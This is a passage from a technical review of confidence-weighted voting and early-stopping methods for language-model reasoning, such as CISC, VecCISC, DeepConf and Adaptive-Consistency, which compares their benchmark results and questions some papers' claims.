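Models also tend to give nearly every answer a high stated rating. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that gpt-4.1-mini's ratings on AIME problems were almost constant, averaging 92 out of 100, and that the model gave ratings in a readable form on only 3 of 50 problems. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 models, found that ratings bunched in a narrow range carry little information about individual answers.

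Ratings can help when they vary. Zhang and colleagues took 16 answers per question from gpt-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. Majority voting scored 73.1%, weighting by three levels of stated confidence scored 75.3%, and weighting by a 0–10 score reached 78.3%. But the prompt used for majority voting did not ask for confidence, so the change of prompt could explain some of the difference. Training a model to state its confidence can still bring only a small gain. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), weighting 16 answers to trivia questions by trained ratings raised accuracy from 78.59% to 79.05%.

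### VecCISC and the separate critic

CISC's scoring prompt takes little extra compute because the model continues from text it has already processed. In *VecCISC*, Petullo, George and colleagues (2026) used a version that takes more compute, in which a critic model reads the question, the trace and the answer in a separate call and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. They then tried to reduce the number of calls.

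VecCISC first groups the traces by answer. An embedding model converts each trace into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar traces have similar vectors. Within each answer group, a clustering algorithm sorts the traces into at most K clusters, and the critic rates only the trace nearest the centre of each cluster. As in CISC, a softmax converts these ratings into weighted votes. Because each answer keeps at most K traces, clustering also limits how much an answer can gain from being common. Petullo and colleagues tuned K and T on 20% of the questions for each combination of model and dataset.

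The VecCISC experiments covered five models, again none of them trained for long reasoning, on five multiple-choice datasets with 20 traces per question. Averaged over the 25 model-dataset combinations, majority voting scored 67.5%, CISC with the critic 68.2%, and VecCISC 68.3% with hierarchical clustering or 68.1% with k-means. Clustering therefore barely changed average accuracy. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, however, the k-means version averaged 40.0%, the same as majority voting, while CISC reached 40.7%.

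Petullo and colleagues also tried picking K traces at random from each answer group. With Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from VecCISC's 77.4% to 54.7%. They take this as evidence for clustering, but the drop is suspiciously large because both versions should keep the same number of traces for each answer, so only the critic's ratings could change the result. The two versions may have differed in some other way, such as the value of K.

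The paper's headline claim is a 47% reduction in total tokens, but this does not follow from its other figures. Critic calls take 77% of all tokens, and VecCISC reduces critic tokens by 32% to 36%, depending on the clustering method. This reduces total tokens by about 24% to 28%. The number of sampling tokens does not change, so total tokens cannot fall by a larger percentage than critic tokens do.

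### Scoring or more votes?

In Taubenfeld and colleagues' setup, scoring a trace adds about 20 prompt tokens and one generated token, less than 5% of the length of the question and trace. Ten scored traces therefore use fewer tokens than 10.5 unscored ones, and with P(True) they performed as well as 18.6 unscored ones. For those models, scoring was clearly a better use of tokens than sampling more traces. It requires access to the model's probabilities and software that can reuse the processed trace instead of processing it again.

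A separate critic is much harder to justify. If critic calls take 77% of the tokens, then sampling and scoring 20 traces uses as many tokens as sampling about 87 traces without scores. VecCISC's 28% saving lowers that number to about 63. Petullo and colleagues compared only votes on 20 traces, so it is unclear whether the critic's gain of less than one point would remain if the plain vote used more traces.

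This calculation treats all tokens alike, though reading a token usually costs less than generating one. In an example from *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), checking one problem uses as many tokens as 8 extra attempts if only generated tokens are counted, and as many as 19 if input tokens are counted too.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared voting with asking a model to pick the best of eight of its own solutions, all shown in one prompt. The tests used small Qwen2.5 models on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Taking the most common of the same eight answers was better by 5.3 to 17.3 points for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was 2.0 points or less and could be due to chance. The smallest model chose the first solution about three quarters of the time. Scoring each trace separately,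 as CISC does, avoids that bias, so the result is stronger evidence against having a model choose a single winner than against weighting votes.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain why self-checking often fails to improve on majority voting in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. They drew four answers per question from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. On GSM8K, answers with three of the four votes were right 77.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for answers with one vote. A checker would have to approve right answers more than 32 times as often as wrong ones to justify overturning a 3–1 vote. When the models checked their own answers, the ratio was only 1.6. Any ratio above 1 is enough to break a tie, but 1.6 is too low to overrule even a narrow lead. Letting these verdicts override the vote lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 3.3 points on three mathematics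 benchmarks.

With the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the checker, the same procedure raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.9 points and used 44% to 100% more tokens. Agrawal and colleagues did not test a plain vote with the same number of tokens. They think it unlikely that four more samples would have matched the gain, since the fourth sample had added only 0.6 to 1.4 points. They also did not test the larger model answering the questions alone.

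Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, did make that kind of comparison, using three reasoning models on 150 competition problems. They let eight answers from a second model overturn a 16-trace vote when enough of them agreed. When the second model was the stronger one, the combination showed no clear advantage over a plain vote among its eight answers. Eight more answers from the original model rarely changed the result, and never did when at least seven had to agree on a different answer. After 16 traces, sampling more answers from the same model may therefore add as little as a weak score does.

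## DeepConf: keeping only the most confident traces

A separate critic has to read every trace again, which can take more compute than writing the traces did. DeepConf, short for *Deep Think with Confidence*, avoids this by using the probabilities the model produces as it writes. Fu and colleagues posted the method in August 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Unlike self-certainty voting, DeepConf can score a trace by its least confident stretch or its ending instead of its overall average, and it can discard 90% of the traces before the vote. The online version stops low-confidence traces while the model is still writing them. The offline version scores finished traces, so it can improve accuracy but saves no tokens.

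### From token confidence to trace confidence

DeepConf's token confidence is self-certainty restricted to the k most probable tokens, with a constant left out:

C = −(1/k) · sum of log p(j) over the k most probable tokens j.

Fu and colleagues use k = 20. If the leading token has 99% of the probability and the other 19 share the remaining 1% equally, C is 7.2. If the leading token has 50% and the others share the rest equally, C is 3.5. Real scores are often much higher. The published code has a default threshold of 17, which corresponds to 20 probabilities with a geometric mean of about 4 in 100 million. Like self-certainty, the score mostly measures how improbable the alternatives to the leading token are.

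There are several ways to turn these token scores into one score per trace.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean confidence | Average of C over the whole trace |
| Group confidence | Average of C over a sliding window, usually the latest 2,048 tokens, giving a new value at each position |
| Lowest group confidence | The smallest group confidence in the trace |
| Bottom-10% confidence | Average of the lowest tenth of the group confidences |
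| Tail confidence | Average of C over the last 2,048 tokens, or over the last 10% of the trace |

The choice of confidence measure can change how traces rank. Suppose trace A has a confidence of 17 except for a stretch in the middle, a tenth of its length, where it drops to 12. Trace B stays at 16.4 throughout. A has the higher mean (16.5) and the higher tail confidence, but if the window fits inside A's dip, B has the higher lowest group confidence (16.4 versus 12).

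Fu and colleagues argue that an average over thousands of tokens can hide the point where the reasoning broke down. They observed sharp drops in confidence around repeated expressions such as "wait", "however" and "think again", and they believe these drops lead to later errors. They justify tail confidence by arguing that reasoning often gets worse towards the end of a long trace, where the final answer takes shape. As evidence, they plot scores for 4,096 traces of each HMMT problem, and right and wrong traces overlap less on the bottom-10% and tail measures than on the mean. But the plot pools all 30 problems, so some of the separation may come from differences between problems, which cannot help a vote among traces of the same problem.

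Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined the dips in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. At words such as "Wait", confidence fell by 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations and then recovered over about 50 tokens. The dips had the same shape in right and wrong traces, but wrong traces contained slightly more of these words (6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on MATH-500 problems, and 7.7 against 6.9 on GSM8K). A 50-token dip fills only about a fortieth of a 2,048-token window, so a single dip barely affects group confidence. A low group confidence therefore indicates a long uncertain stretch or many dips close together.

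### The vote and the experiments

To vote, DeepConf scores every trace with one of the confidence measures, keeps the top 10% or the top 90%, and adds up the scores of the remaining traces for each answer. With 512 traces, that leaves about 51 or about 461. The remaining traces have such similar scores that the result is almost an unweighted vote among them.

Fu and colleagues tested five open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The GPT-OSS models, from OpenAI, ran at their high reasoning setting. The benchmarks were AIME 2024 and 2025, BRUMO 2025, HMMT 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. There are no GPQA results for the two GPT-OSS models, which leaves 23 combinations of model and benchmark. Each accuracy is an average over 64 votes, each using 512 traces drawn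 from the pools of 4,096.

### Weighting changes almost nothing

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 23 combinations. Plain majority voting scores 83.0%.

| Measure | All traces, weighted | Top 90% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Lowest group | 83.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| Bottom 10% | 83.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
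| Last 10% of the trace | 83.1 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| First 10% of the trace | 83.0 | 82.9 | 81.9 |

Weighting every trace by its mean confidence leaves the average at 83.0%, and no single combination changes by more than 0.4 points. The raw scores are too close together to have a larger effect, which is why Kang and colleagues had switched to ranks. For example, if correct traces score 3% higher on average, the weights can overturn a wrong answer's lead of 259 votes to 253, but not one of 260 to 252.

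Filtering depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. The useful top-10% filters reach 83.9% to 84.6%, a gain of about 1 to 1.6 points. According to Fu and colleagues, the opening of a trace is mostly setup and planning and is a poor guide to whether the answer will be right. Filtering on the opening, shown in the last row of the table, lowers accuracy by 1.1 points. This is a rough estimate of the loss from discarding 90% of the votes without a good reason, and a useful score has to make up for that loss before it can improve on majority voting.

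### Large gains for one model, losses for others

The averages don't reflect the large differences between models. This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when only the top 10% of traces by mean confidence vote instead of all traces.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | +6.6 | +6.3 | +0.2 | +14.7 | −0.9 | +5.4 |
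| Qwen3-32B | +7.9 | +1.9 | 0.0 | −0.9 | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +6.6 | −8.6 | +2.0 | +2.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | −1.3 | +0.4 | −3.4 | – | −1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | +0.9 | −1.0 | −12.6 | – | −3.2 |

On HMMT 2025, the filter raises DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 84.3% and lowers GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 80.3%. Each change amounts to about four questions out of 30. On AIME 2025, the filter lowers Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 82.6% to 74.0%. Every other top-10% filter also lowers the model's accuracy on this test, including the one based on the opening of the trace, which reduces it to 73.8%.

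The GPT-OSS models start with much higher scores, so they have less to gain, but that does not explain why their scores fall. Over the four competitions, DeepSeek-8B gains a net 8 questions out of 120 and GPT-OSS-120B loses about 4. The filter's average gain comes entirely from DeepSeek-8B, since the other 18 combinations lose 0.3 points on average.

The local measures do better on this test. Without DeepSeek-8B, the top-10% filters still gain 0.4 points with the last 2,048 tokens, 0.5 with the last tenth of the trace and 0.7 with the lowest group. Lowest group confidence also avoids the worst failure, as GPT-OSS-120B falls only from 92.9% to 92.0% on HMMT. However, it helps DeepSeek-8B less there, reaching 79.0% instead of 84.3%. These results are the paper's best evidence for measuring confidence over parts of a trace, though the differences are small for tests of this size.

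### The rise to 99.9%

In the paper's best-known result, DeepConf raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 97.0% with majority voting to 99.9%, using only the top 10% of traces by tail confidence. The test has 30 questions, so the average number correct rose by less than one, from 29.1 to 29.97. The gain most likely came from a single problem that majority voting nearly always got wrong and DeepConf nearly always got right.

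The same filter lowers the same model from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT 2025, a loss of slightly more than one question. Over all four competitions, it gains about 0.7 questions out of 120. The baseline is also uncertain. Fu and colleagues report that a plain vote by GPT-OSS-120B with 512 traces on BRUMO 2025 scores 86.7% in the offline experiments and 83.8% in the online ones, a difference of 2.9 points, which is as large as the headline gain.

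### Science questions

Results on GPQA-Diamond depend on the measure. The table gives accuracy in percent, with all the filters keeping the top 10%.

| Model | Majority voting | Mean | Lowest group | Bottom 10% | Last 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 72.5 | 71.6 | 71.9 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8 | 63.9 | 65.5 | 62.7 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.2 | 73.3 | 72.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

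Tail confidence raises accuracy for all three models, by 0.3 to 1.9 points, while bottom-10% confidence lowers it for all three. With 198 questions, a gain of 1.9 points is a net gain of four correct answers, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek-8B benefits greatly on mathematics but loses accuracy here with three of the four measures.

### When the most confident traces are wrong

Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to rare cases in which "confidence concentrates on an incorrect answer", which they call a key limitation of the method. Suppose 300 of 512 traces give the right answer and 212 give the same wrong one. If the 51 most confident traces include 15 of the right ones and 36 of the wrong ones, filtering changes the winner from the right answer to the wrong one. The filter cannot detect this, because the scores would look the same if the confident minority were right.

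Fu and colleagues compared each method at its best number of traces, using lowest group confidence on the four competitions. The top-10% filter beat majority voting in 12 of 20 combinations, by up to 9.4 points, and did worse in the other eight, by up to 4.7. The average gain was 1.2 points. They recommend keeping the top 90% when stability matters most. In the same comparison, results with that setting ranged from 0.2 points below majority voting to 0.7 above it, with an average gain of 0.17.

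The looser filter is safer because it discards only about 51 of the 512 traces. Ignoring small differences in weight, it cannot reverse a lead of more than about 51 votes. In the example above, the right answer leads by 88 votes, so it wins even if every discarded trace is a right one. For the same reason, the filter can rarely make a right answer win when it is behind.

However, the 90% setting with bottom-10% confidence lowers GPQA accuracy by 1.3 points for DeepSeek-8B, 2.2 for Qwen3-32B and 3.0 for Qwen3-8B. The reason is unclear, since lowest group confidence, a very similar measure, shows no such drop.

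### Choosing the settings without seeing the answers

DeepConf can run without hyperparameter tuning, as its abstract says, but a user still has to pick a confidence measure and a cutoff. The appendix reports 25 combinations, and the best one depends on the model and the test. Fu and colleagues also tried keeping the top 75%, 50% and 25% of traces by lowest group confidence, on three models and four competitions. Keeping the top 10% was best in only 6 of the 12 cases. Qwen3-32B scored 67.3% on HMMT with the top 25%, its best result, and 64.4% with the top 10%. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, every cutoff stricter than 90% was worse than majority voting. On average, keeping the top 25% scored 82.4%, nearly as high as the top 10% at 82.6%, while majority voting scored 80.2%. This comparison left out the GPT-OSS models, for which strict filtering works worst.

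The published results allow a rough test of a blind choice. For each model, take whichever of the 25 settings had the best average on the other four models, and see how it does on the model left out. This selects lowest group confidence for DeepSeek-8B and a version of tail confidence for the other four, always with the 10% cutoff. The changes from majority voting are:

| Model left out | Average change (points) |
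|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | +4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.1 |

The average gain over all 23 combinations is 0.9 points, about half the gain from choosing the best setting with hindsight. Nearly all of it comes from DeepSeek-8B, and the change for the other four models together is about zero. Even this test slightly favors DeepConf, because the settings are chosen and scored on the same questions, although with different models.

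*Adapter Thickets* (2026) used a stricter procedure with a simpler score, the average log-probability of the sampled tokens. It used cross-validation to choose whether to keep all the traces, the top half, the top quarter or only the best one, so the answer to a question never influenced the cutoff used on it. With 160 votes, filtering gained 0.4 to 0.5 points on average for three of the four sources of traces. One of these, an ordinary model without extra training, gained in all 16 settings. The fourth source, whose errors were the most strongly correlated, gained nothing. Choosing the cutoff without seeing the answers can therefore give a small but reliable improvement.

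### Independent tests

*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* reports the most favourable replication. It used DeepConf's published code as a baseline for a new method, with 512 traces per question on the same four competitions. Averaged over four models, majority voting scored 69.2%, weighting by mean confidence 69.8%, and keeping the top 10% of traces by tail confidence 72.9%. This strict filter did better than majority voting in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and competition, equally well in 6 and worse in 1. DeepSeek-8B again improved greatly on HMMT, from 70.0% to 83.3%. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, answered five more questions correctly on AIME 2025 but two fewer on HMMT, where it fell from 20.0% to 13.3%.

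GPT-OSS-20B gained 2.5 points on average in this test, whereas the same filter had lowered its score by about 1 point in the original experiments. The replication did not use the model's high reasoning setting, and the plain vote scored only 82.5% instead of about 92%, so there were more errors for a filter to correct. The replication also left out the Qwen3 models, on the grounds that their training controls entropy in a way that disrupts confidence patterns. Qwen3-8B had one of the largest losses in the original paper, so the average of 72.9% may overstate how well the method works.

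Iwase and colleagues found much weaker results. They gave each method a budget of 5 million tokens per question and kept the top 10% of traces by tail confidence. With GPT-OSS-20B, filtering did worse than majority voting on all four of their benchmarks, lowering accuracy from 90.0% to 87.6% on AIME 2025 and from 53.7% to 47.2% on olympiad-level science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it raised accuracy by 0.9 points on AIME 2025 but lowered it from 83.3% to 77.0% on BRUMO 2025. However, the votes were drawn repeatedly from a pool of only 128 traces per question, so the 10% filter left about 13 different traces regardless of the budget.

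Their within-question AUROC figures do not have that problem. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the average is 0.57 for tail confidence, 0.51 for self-certainty over the whole trace and 0.49 for bottom-10% confidence. This supports the idea that the end of a trace is more informative than the whole, but not that its least confident stretches are. The results vary by model, and for Ministral3-14B tail confidence averages only 0.38, so a strict filter tends to favor incorrect traces.

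Small samples are a problem in other tests too. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) drew 128 traces per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. Keeping the top 10% by tail confidence lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 74.7% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and by 1 point each on MATH and GSM8K. Keeping the top 90% made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues attribute the drops to the small number of remaining votes, about 13 instead of 51. They did not include a plain vote among 13 random traces, which would have shown whether that is the whole explanation.

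With 16 traces per question, Mallappa found no consistent gain from any confidence score at cutoffs from 6% to 75%. On 200 MATH-500 problems, filtered votes scored between 89.0% and 92.0%, compared with 92.0% for the full vote. Filtering could have added at most 0.5 points, because the right answer appeared among the traces on only 92.5% of problems. There was more room for improvement on GSM8K, where 98.0% of questions had at least one right trace, but filtered votes scored between 87.7% and 93.3%, compared with 91.0% for the full vote. Lowest group confidence had a within-question AUROC of 0.585 on MATH-500 and 0.625 on GSM8K, and most of this signal came from its correlation with trace length. Many of the traces were shorter than the 2,048-token window, so their lowest group confidence was the same as their mean confidence.

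DeepConf has had small gains over majority voting in settings far from the original one. On WebArena-Lite, a test of browsing tasks, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% for the best version of DeepConf and 43.2% for majority voting. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) tests DeepConf on GSM8K with eight traces from a model with half a billion parameters. DeepConf scored 33.4%, compared with 31.6% for majority voting at a sampling temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised the majority-voting score to 41.3%.

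## DeepConf during generation: stopping low-confidence traces early

The offline version of DeepConf generates 512 complete traces and then discards most of them. To avoid some of this work, the online version stops a trace as soon as its confidence falls too low and stops sampling once the finished traces agree.

### The procedure

For each question, the model first writes 16 complete warm-up traces. DeepConf scores each trace by its lowest group confidence, which is the lowest average token confidence over any window of 2,048 tokens, and uses these scores to set a threshold. The top 10% of warm-up traces pass the threshold in the aggressive setting, DeepConf-low, and the top 90% pass in the cautious setting, DeepConf-high.

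The model then generates more traces, and DeepConf stops any trace whose average confidence over the latest window falls below the threshold. A stopped trace has no answer, so it isn't counted in the vote. Before each new trace, DeepConf adds up the confidence weights of the finished traces and ends sampling if one answer has at least 95% of the total. Otherwise it continues up to a budget of, say, 512 traces.

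Lowest group confidence suits early stopping because it cannot rise as a trace grows. A trace that drops below the threshold would fail the same filter at the end, however confident the rest of it was.

In an invented example, the 16 warm-up traces score 17.9, 17.4, 16.8, 16.5, 16.3, 16.1, 15.9, 15.8, 15.6, 15.5, 15.3, 15.0, 14.8, 14.5, 14.1 and 13.6. Two traces reach the aggressive threshold of 17.4, and 14 reach the cautious threshold of 14.5. The answer is 204 in 15 traces and 180 in the one scoring 15.8. This gives 204 a 93.7% share of the weight, which is not enough to stop sampling.

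Under the aggressive setting, trace 17 starts with high confidence, but after 7,000 tokens its window average drops to 17.3 and the software stops it. Trace 18 never falls below 17.6 and finishes with the answer 204. Three more traces, with scores of 18.1, 17.5 and 17.8, also finish with 204. That answer now has 95.1% of the weight, so sampling ends. If one new trace in ten finishes, getting these four votes takes about 40 traces. At 20,000 tokens for a complete trace and 10,000 for a stopped one, the question uses 760,000 tokens in total, compared with 10.2 million for 512 complete traces.

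An unweighted vote with the same 95% rule would use even fewer tokens here. Four more complete traces answering 204 would make the count 19 to 1, using 400,000 tokens in total. Stopped traces use tokens without adding votes, so a strict confidence threshold can delay agreement.

The threshold is also imprecise, because the aggressive setting bases it on the top one or two of 16 scores. If it equals the second-highest score, there is a 90% chance that between about 2% and 26% of later traces will pass. Fu and colleagues compared warm-ups of 8, 16 and 32 traces. For DeepSeek-8B on HMMT, online accuracy was 2.2, 1.5 and 0.8 points below the offline filter's, respectively. Most other differences were under one point.

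### Accuracy and tokens at a budget of 512

The table compares online DeepConf with majority voting over 512 complete traces. Token savings are pooled across all the benchmarks for each model, and accuracy changes are averages in percentage points.

| Model | Cautious: tokens saved | Cautious: accuracy | Aggressive: tokens saved | Aggressive: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 36% | −0.2 | 68% | +3.4 |
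| Qwen3-8B | 31% | +0.3 | 54% | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39% | +0.5 | 55% | +1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37% | +0.1 | 77% | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43% | +0.1 | 79% | 0.0 |

On individual benchmarks, the aggressive setting saved 44% to 85% of tokens and the cautious one 17% to 59%. The largest saving was for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, where tokens fell from 323 million to 49 million and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%.

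The aggressive setting lowered accuracy in 7 of the 23 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, from 82.5% to 78.1%, and the other six were one point or less. The cautious setting never lowered accuracy by more than 0.9 points.

Majority voting often stops improving well before 512 traces, so a fixed vote of that size is an easy baseline to beat on token use. Fu and colleagues therefore also varied the budget from 32 to 512 traces and checked whether DeepConf could match majority voting's accuracy with fewer tokens. Across 20 combinations of model and competition, the aggressive setting failed to match it with fewer tokens in 8, including 5 of the 8 combinations that used GPT-OSS models.

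### Most of the saving can come from agreement

Fu and colleagues separated the two sources of saving in a test of Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024.

| Method | Tokens (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 512 traces | 200 | 84.8% |
| Cautious cutting only | 194 | 86.4% |
| Cautious cutting and agreement stop | 88 | 86.4% |
| Aggressive cutting only | 140 | 89.5% |
| Aggressive cutting and agreement stop | 66 | 89.5% |

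Cautious cutting alone saves only 3% of the tokens. The agreement stop accounts for nearly all the rest of that setting's 56% saving. Aggressive cutting alone saves 30%, and the agreement stop then halves the remaining tokens.

The ablation does not include majority voting with an agreement stop but no confidence scores. The cautious setting cuts so little that it is a close substitute, and it suggests that such a vote would use about 90 million tokens. The full aggressive method saves about a quarter of that, not two thirds. It also has higher accuracy on this test, which an agreement stop alone would not provide.

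The savings from cutting traces early vary by model. Across all five benchmarks, aggressive cutting alone saves 55% of tokens for DeepSeek-8B, 36% for Qwen3-8B and 27% for Qwen3-32B. Adding the agreement stop raises the savings to 68%, 54% and 55%.

The token savings also depend on the size of the budget, because the warm-up traces always run to the end. They make up 3% of a 512-trace budget but half of a 32-trace one. With 32 traces, both mechanisms together cut Qwen3-32B's token use on AIME 2024 by only about 29% at the aggressive setting.

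### What a stopped trace might have answered

A model can correct a mistake partway through a trace, but expressing doubt before the correction may lower its confidence. Stopping the trace at that point would discard a correct answer. *Deep Think with Confidence* does not report how often this happens. Its experiments could have measured it, because the online runs drew on the same pool of complete traces as the offline ones, so the endings of the stopped traces were available.

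The published accuracies show that many stopped traces would have been right. GPT-OSS-120B answers 91.8% of AIME 2025 questions correctly with a single trace. If 90% of traces are stopped, at least 91% of those would have reached the right answer, even if every surviving trace is right. The same calculation gives at least 53% for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT, where single traces are right 58.1% of the time. These losses usually do no harm because the surviving traces give the same answer. They matter when right traces are stopped more often than wrong ones, as probably happened with Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025.

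*Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) defends early stopping on the grounds that reasoning models struggle to correct themselves after a flawed opening. That argument applies to traces that have already gone wrong, but low confidence is only weak evidence of an error. Mallappa found that confidence dips look the same in right and wrong traces, so stopping traces because of low confidence calls for caution.

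### Stopping on agreement alone

Stopping when answers agree is older than DeepConf and needs no access to the model's probabilities. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced a method called Adaptive-Consistency, which draws one trace at a time and estimates whether the current leader would stay ahead. If the two most common answers have v₁ and v₂ votes, the leader's true share of those two answers follows a Beta distribution:

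p ~ Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1).

Sampling stops when the probability that p exceeds one half reaches 95%. Four traces that all agree are enough, as is a split of 6 to 1 or 8 to 2. On mathematics problems, this rule reduced the average number of traces from 40 to 13.8, while accuracy went from 73.2% to 73.1%. The models tested are now obsolete, but the rule depends only on answer counts, so it can also be used with newer models.

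DeepConf's 95% rule is much stricter than Adaptive-Consistency's, because it requires nearly all the votes to agree, while Adaptive-Consistency only requires strong evidence about which answer is ahead. If a model's answers split 60 to 40 between two options, Adaptive-Consistency will stop within 25 traces about half the time, but DeepConf will almost always use its whole budget unless its filter removes the disagreement. A count-based rule might therefore save more than the 90 million tokens estimated above.

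### Giving confident traces more weight in the stopping rule

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, added confidence to Adaptive-Consistency. Their method, ReASC, accepts the first trace's answer outright if its bottom-10% confidence is high enough. Otherwise, it draws more traces and uses the same Beta rule, but each trace adds

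max(1, exp(0.7z))

to its answer's count, where z is the number of standard deviations by which its confidence exceeds the average. A trace one standard deviation above average counts as two votes, and a below-average trace still counts as one.

The tests used five models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, none trained for long reasoning, and up to 16 traces per question. On GSM8K, ReASC reduced Gemma-3-4B's computation by 71% compared with a fixed 16-trace vote, at almost the same accuracy. Adaptive-Consistency had already reduced it by 62%.

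In a separate test with two models, the weighted rule alone used 7% to 15% less computation than Adaptive-Consistency, with equal or slightly higher accuracy. But the weights inflate the total count. If confidence is normally distributed, the average trace counts as 1.47 votes, so the rule would stop sooner even if confidence carried no information. When Kim and colleagues removed the minimum of 1 from the weights, most of the advantage disappeared. On GSM8K, accuracy per unit of computation was 10% higher than Adaptive-Consistency's for Llama-3.2-3B, 6% lower for Qwen2.5-7B and about equal for Gemma-3-27B. They did not test the natural comparison, a plain count with a lower stopping threshold.

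Accepting the answer from a single confident trace looks more useful. With a confidence cutoff set on 128 questions with known answers, Gemma-3-27B answered 61% of GSM8K questions with one trace, and 98.6% of those answers were right. For this decision, the confidence score only has to separate easy questions from hard ones.

Generating traces one at a time saves computation but takes longer. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B, generating four at a time reduced ReASC's running time from 14,125 to 5,509 seconds but raised its computation by 21%. It then used slightly more computation than sequential Adaptive-Consistency.

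### Dropping traces that add nothing new

Sultan and Astudillo (2025), in *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency*, kept all the traces running in parallel and pruned them at intervals. At each check, their algorithm lists the distinct tokens in every partial trace. It then ranks the traces by

(1 − confidence) / number of distinct tokens,

lowest first, where confidence is the geometric mean of the sampled tokens' probabilities. Working down this list, it keeps each trace that contains a token not found in those already kept. Once the kept traces cover every token in the group, it drops the rest. The aim is to keep a varied set of solutions, though different words do not always mean different reasoning.

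With five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, pruning often saved 10% to 35% of tokens without lowering accuracy. These figures assume a well-chosen interval between checks, which Sultan and Astudillo identified using the test answers. They also compared versions of the method in 40 settings. The versions without coverage always pruned the same number of traces. The full method beat random pruning in 92.5% of settings, coverage alone in 82.5%, and confidence alone in 65%. Confidence alone beat coverage alone in 62.5%. Confidence therefore helps here, but these percentages do not show how large the differences were.

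### Spreading traces across questions

The methods so far decide when to stop on each question separately. *PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a shared budget among many questions. It aims to identify the answer that an unlimited vote would return, which it approximates with 64 traces. When all the questions are available in advance, PETS repeatedly gives the next trace to the question where it could most improve the chance of identifying that answer. When questions arrive one by one, it draws four traces for each and uses the split in their answers, such as 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, to decide how many more to draw. It learns these numbers from training questions.

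On GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-4B, PETS needed an average of 2,780 traces in total to match the full vote on every question, compared with 11,013 when every question got the same number of traces. This version of PETS uses only the traces' answers. A second version, which keeps the most confident 70% of traces and weights them by tail confidence, needed 3,667 traces to match its own full weighted vote.

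The confidence-weighted version needed more traces for its vote to settle in 18 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Its accuracy was about 0.3 points higher on average when both versions used the number of traces at which the unweighted one matched its full vote. PETS also needed far fewer traces than a DeepConf baseline on GPQA-Diamond, but trace counts don't include the tokens that DeepConf saves by stopping traces early.

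## Scores fitted to labelled traces: hidden-state readouts and confidence trajectories

Token confidence is calculated with a fixed formula. Another approach is to fit a score to traces that have been marked right or wrong. This requires questions with known answers and often access to the model's internal activations. The fitted score can use evidence that token probabilities miss, and it can give right and wrong traces very different weights. But it may work only for the model or the kind of question that supplied the training traces.

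### Probes and what they read

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads hidden states and predicts whether an answer is right. The simplest version is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

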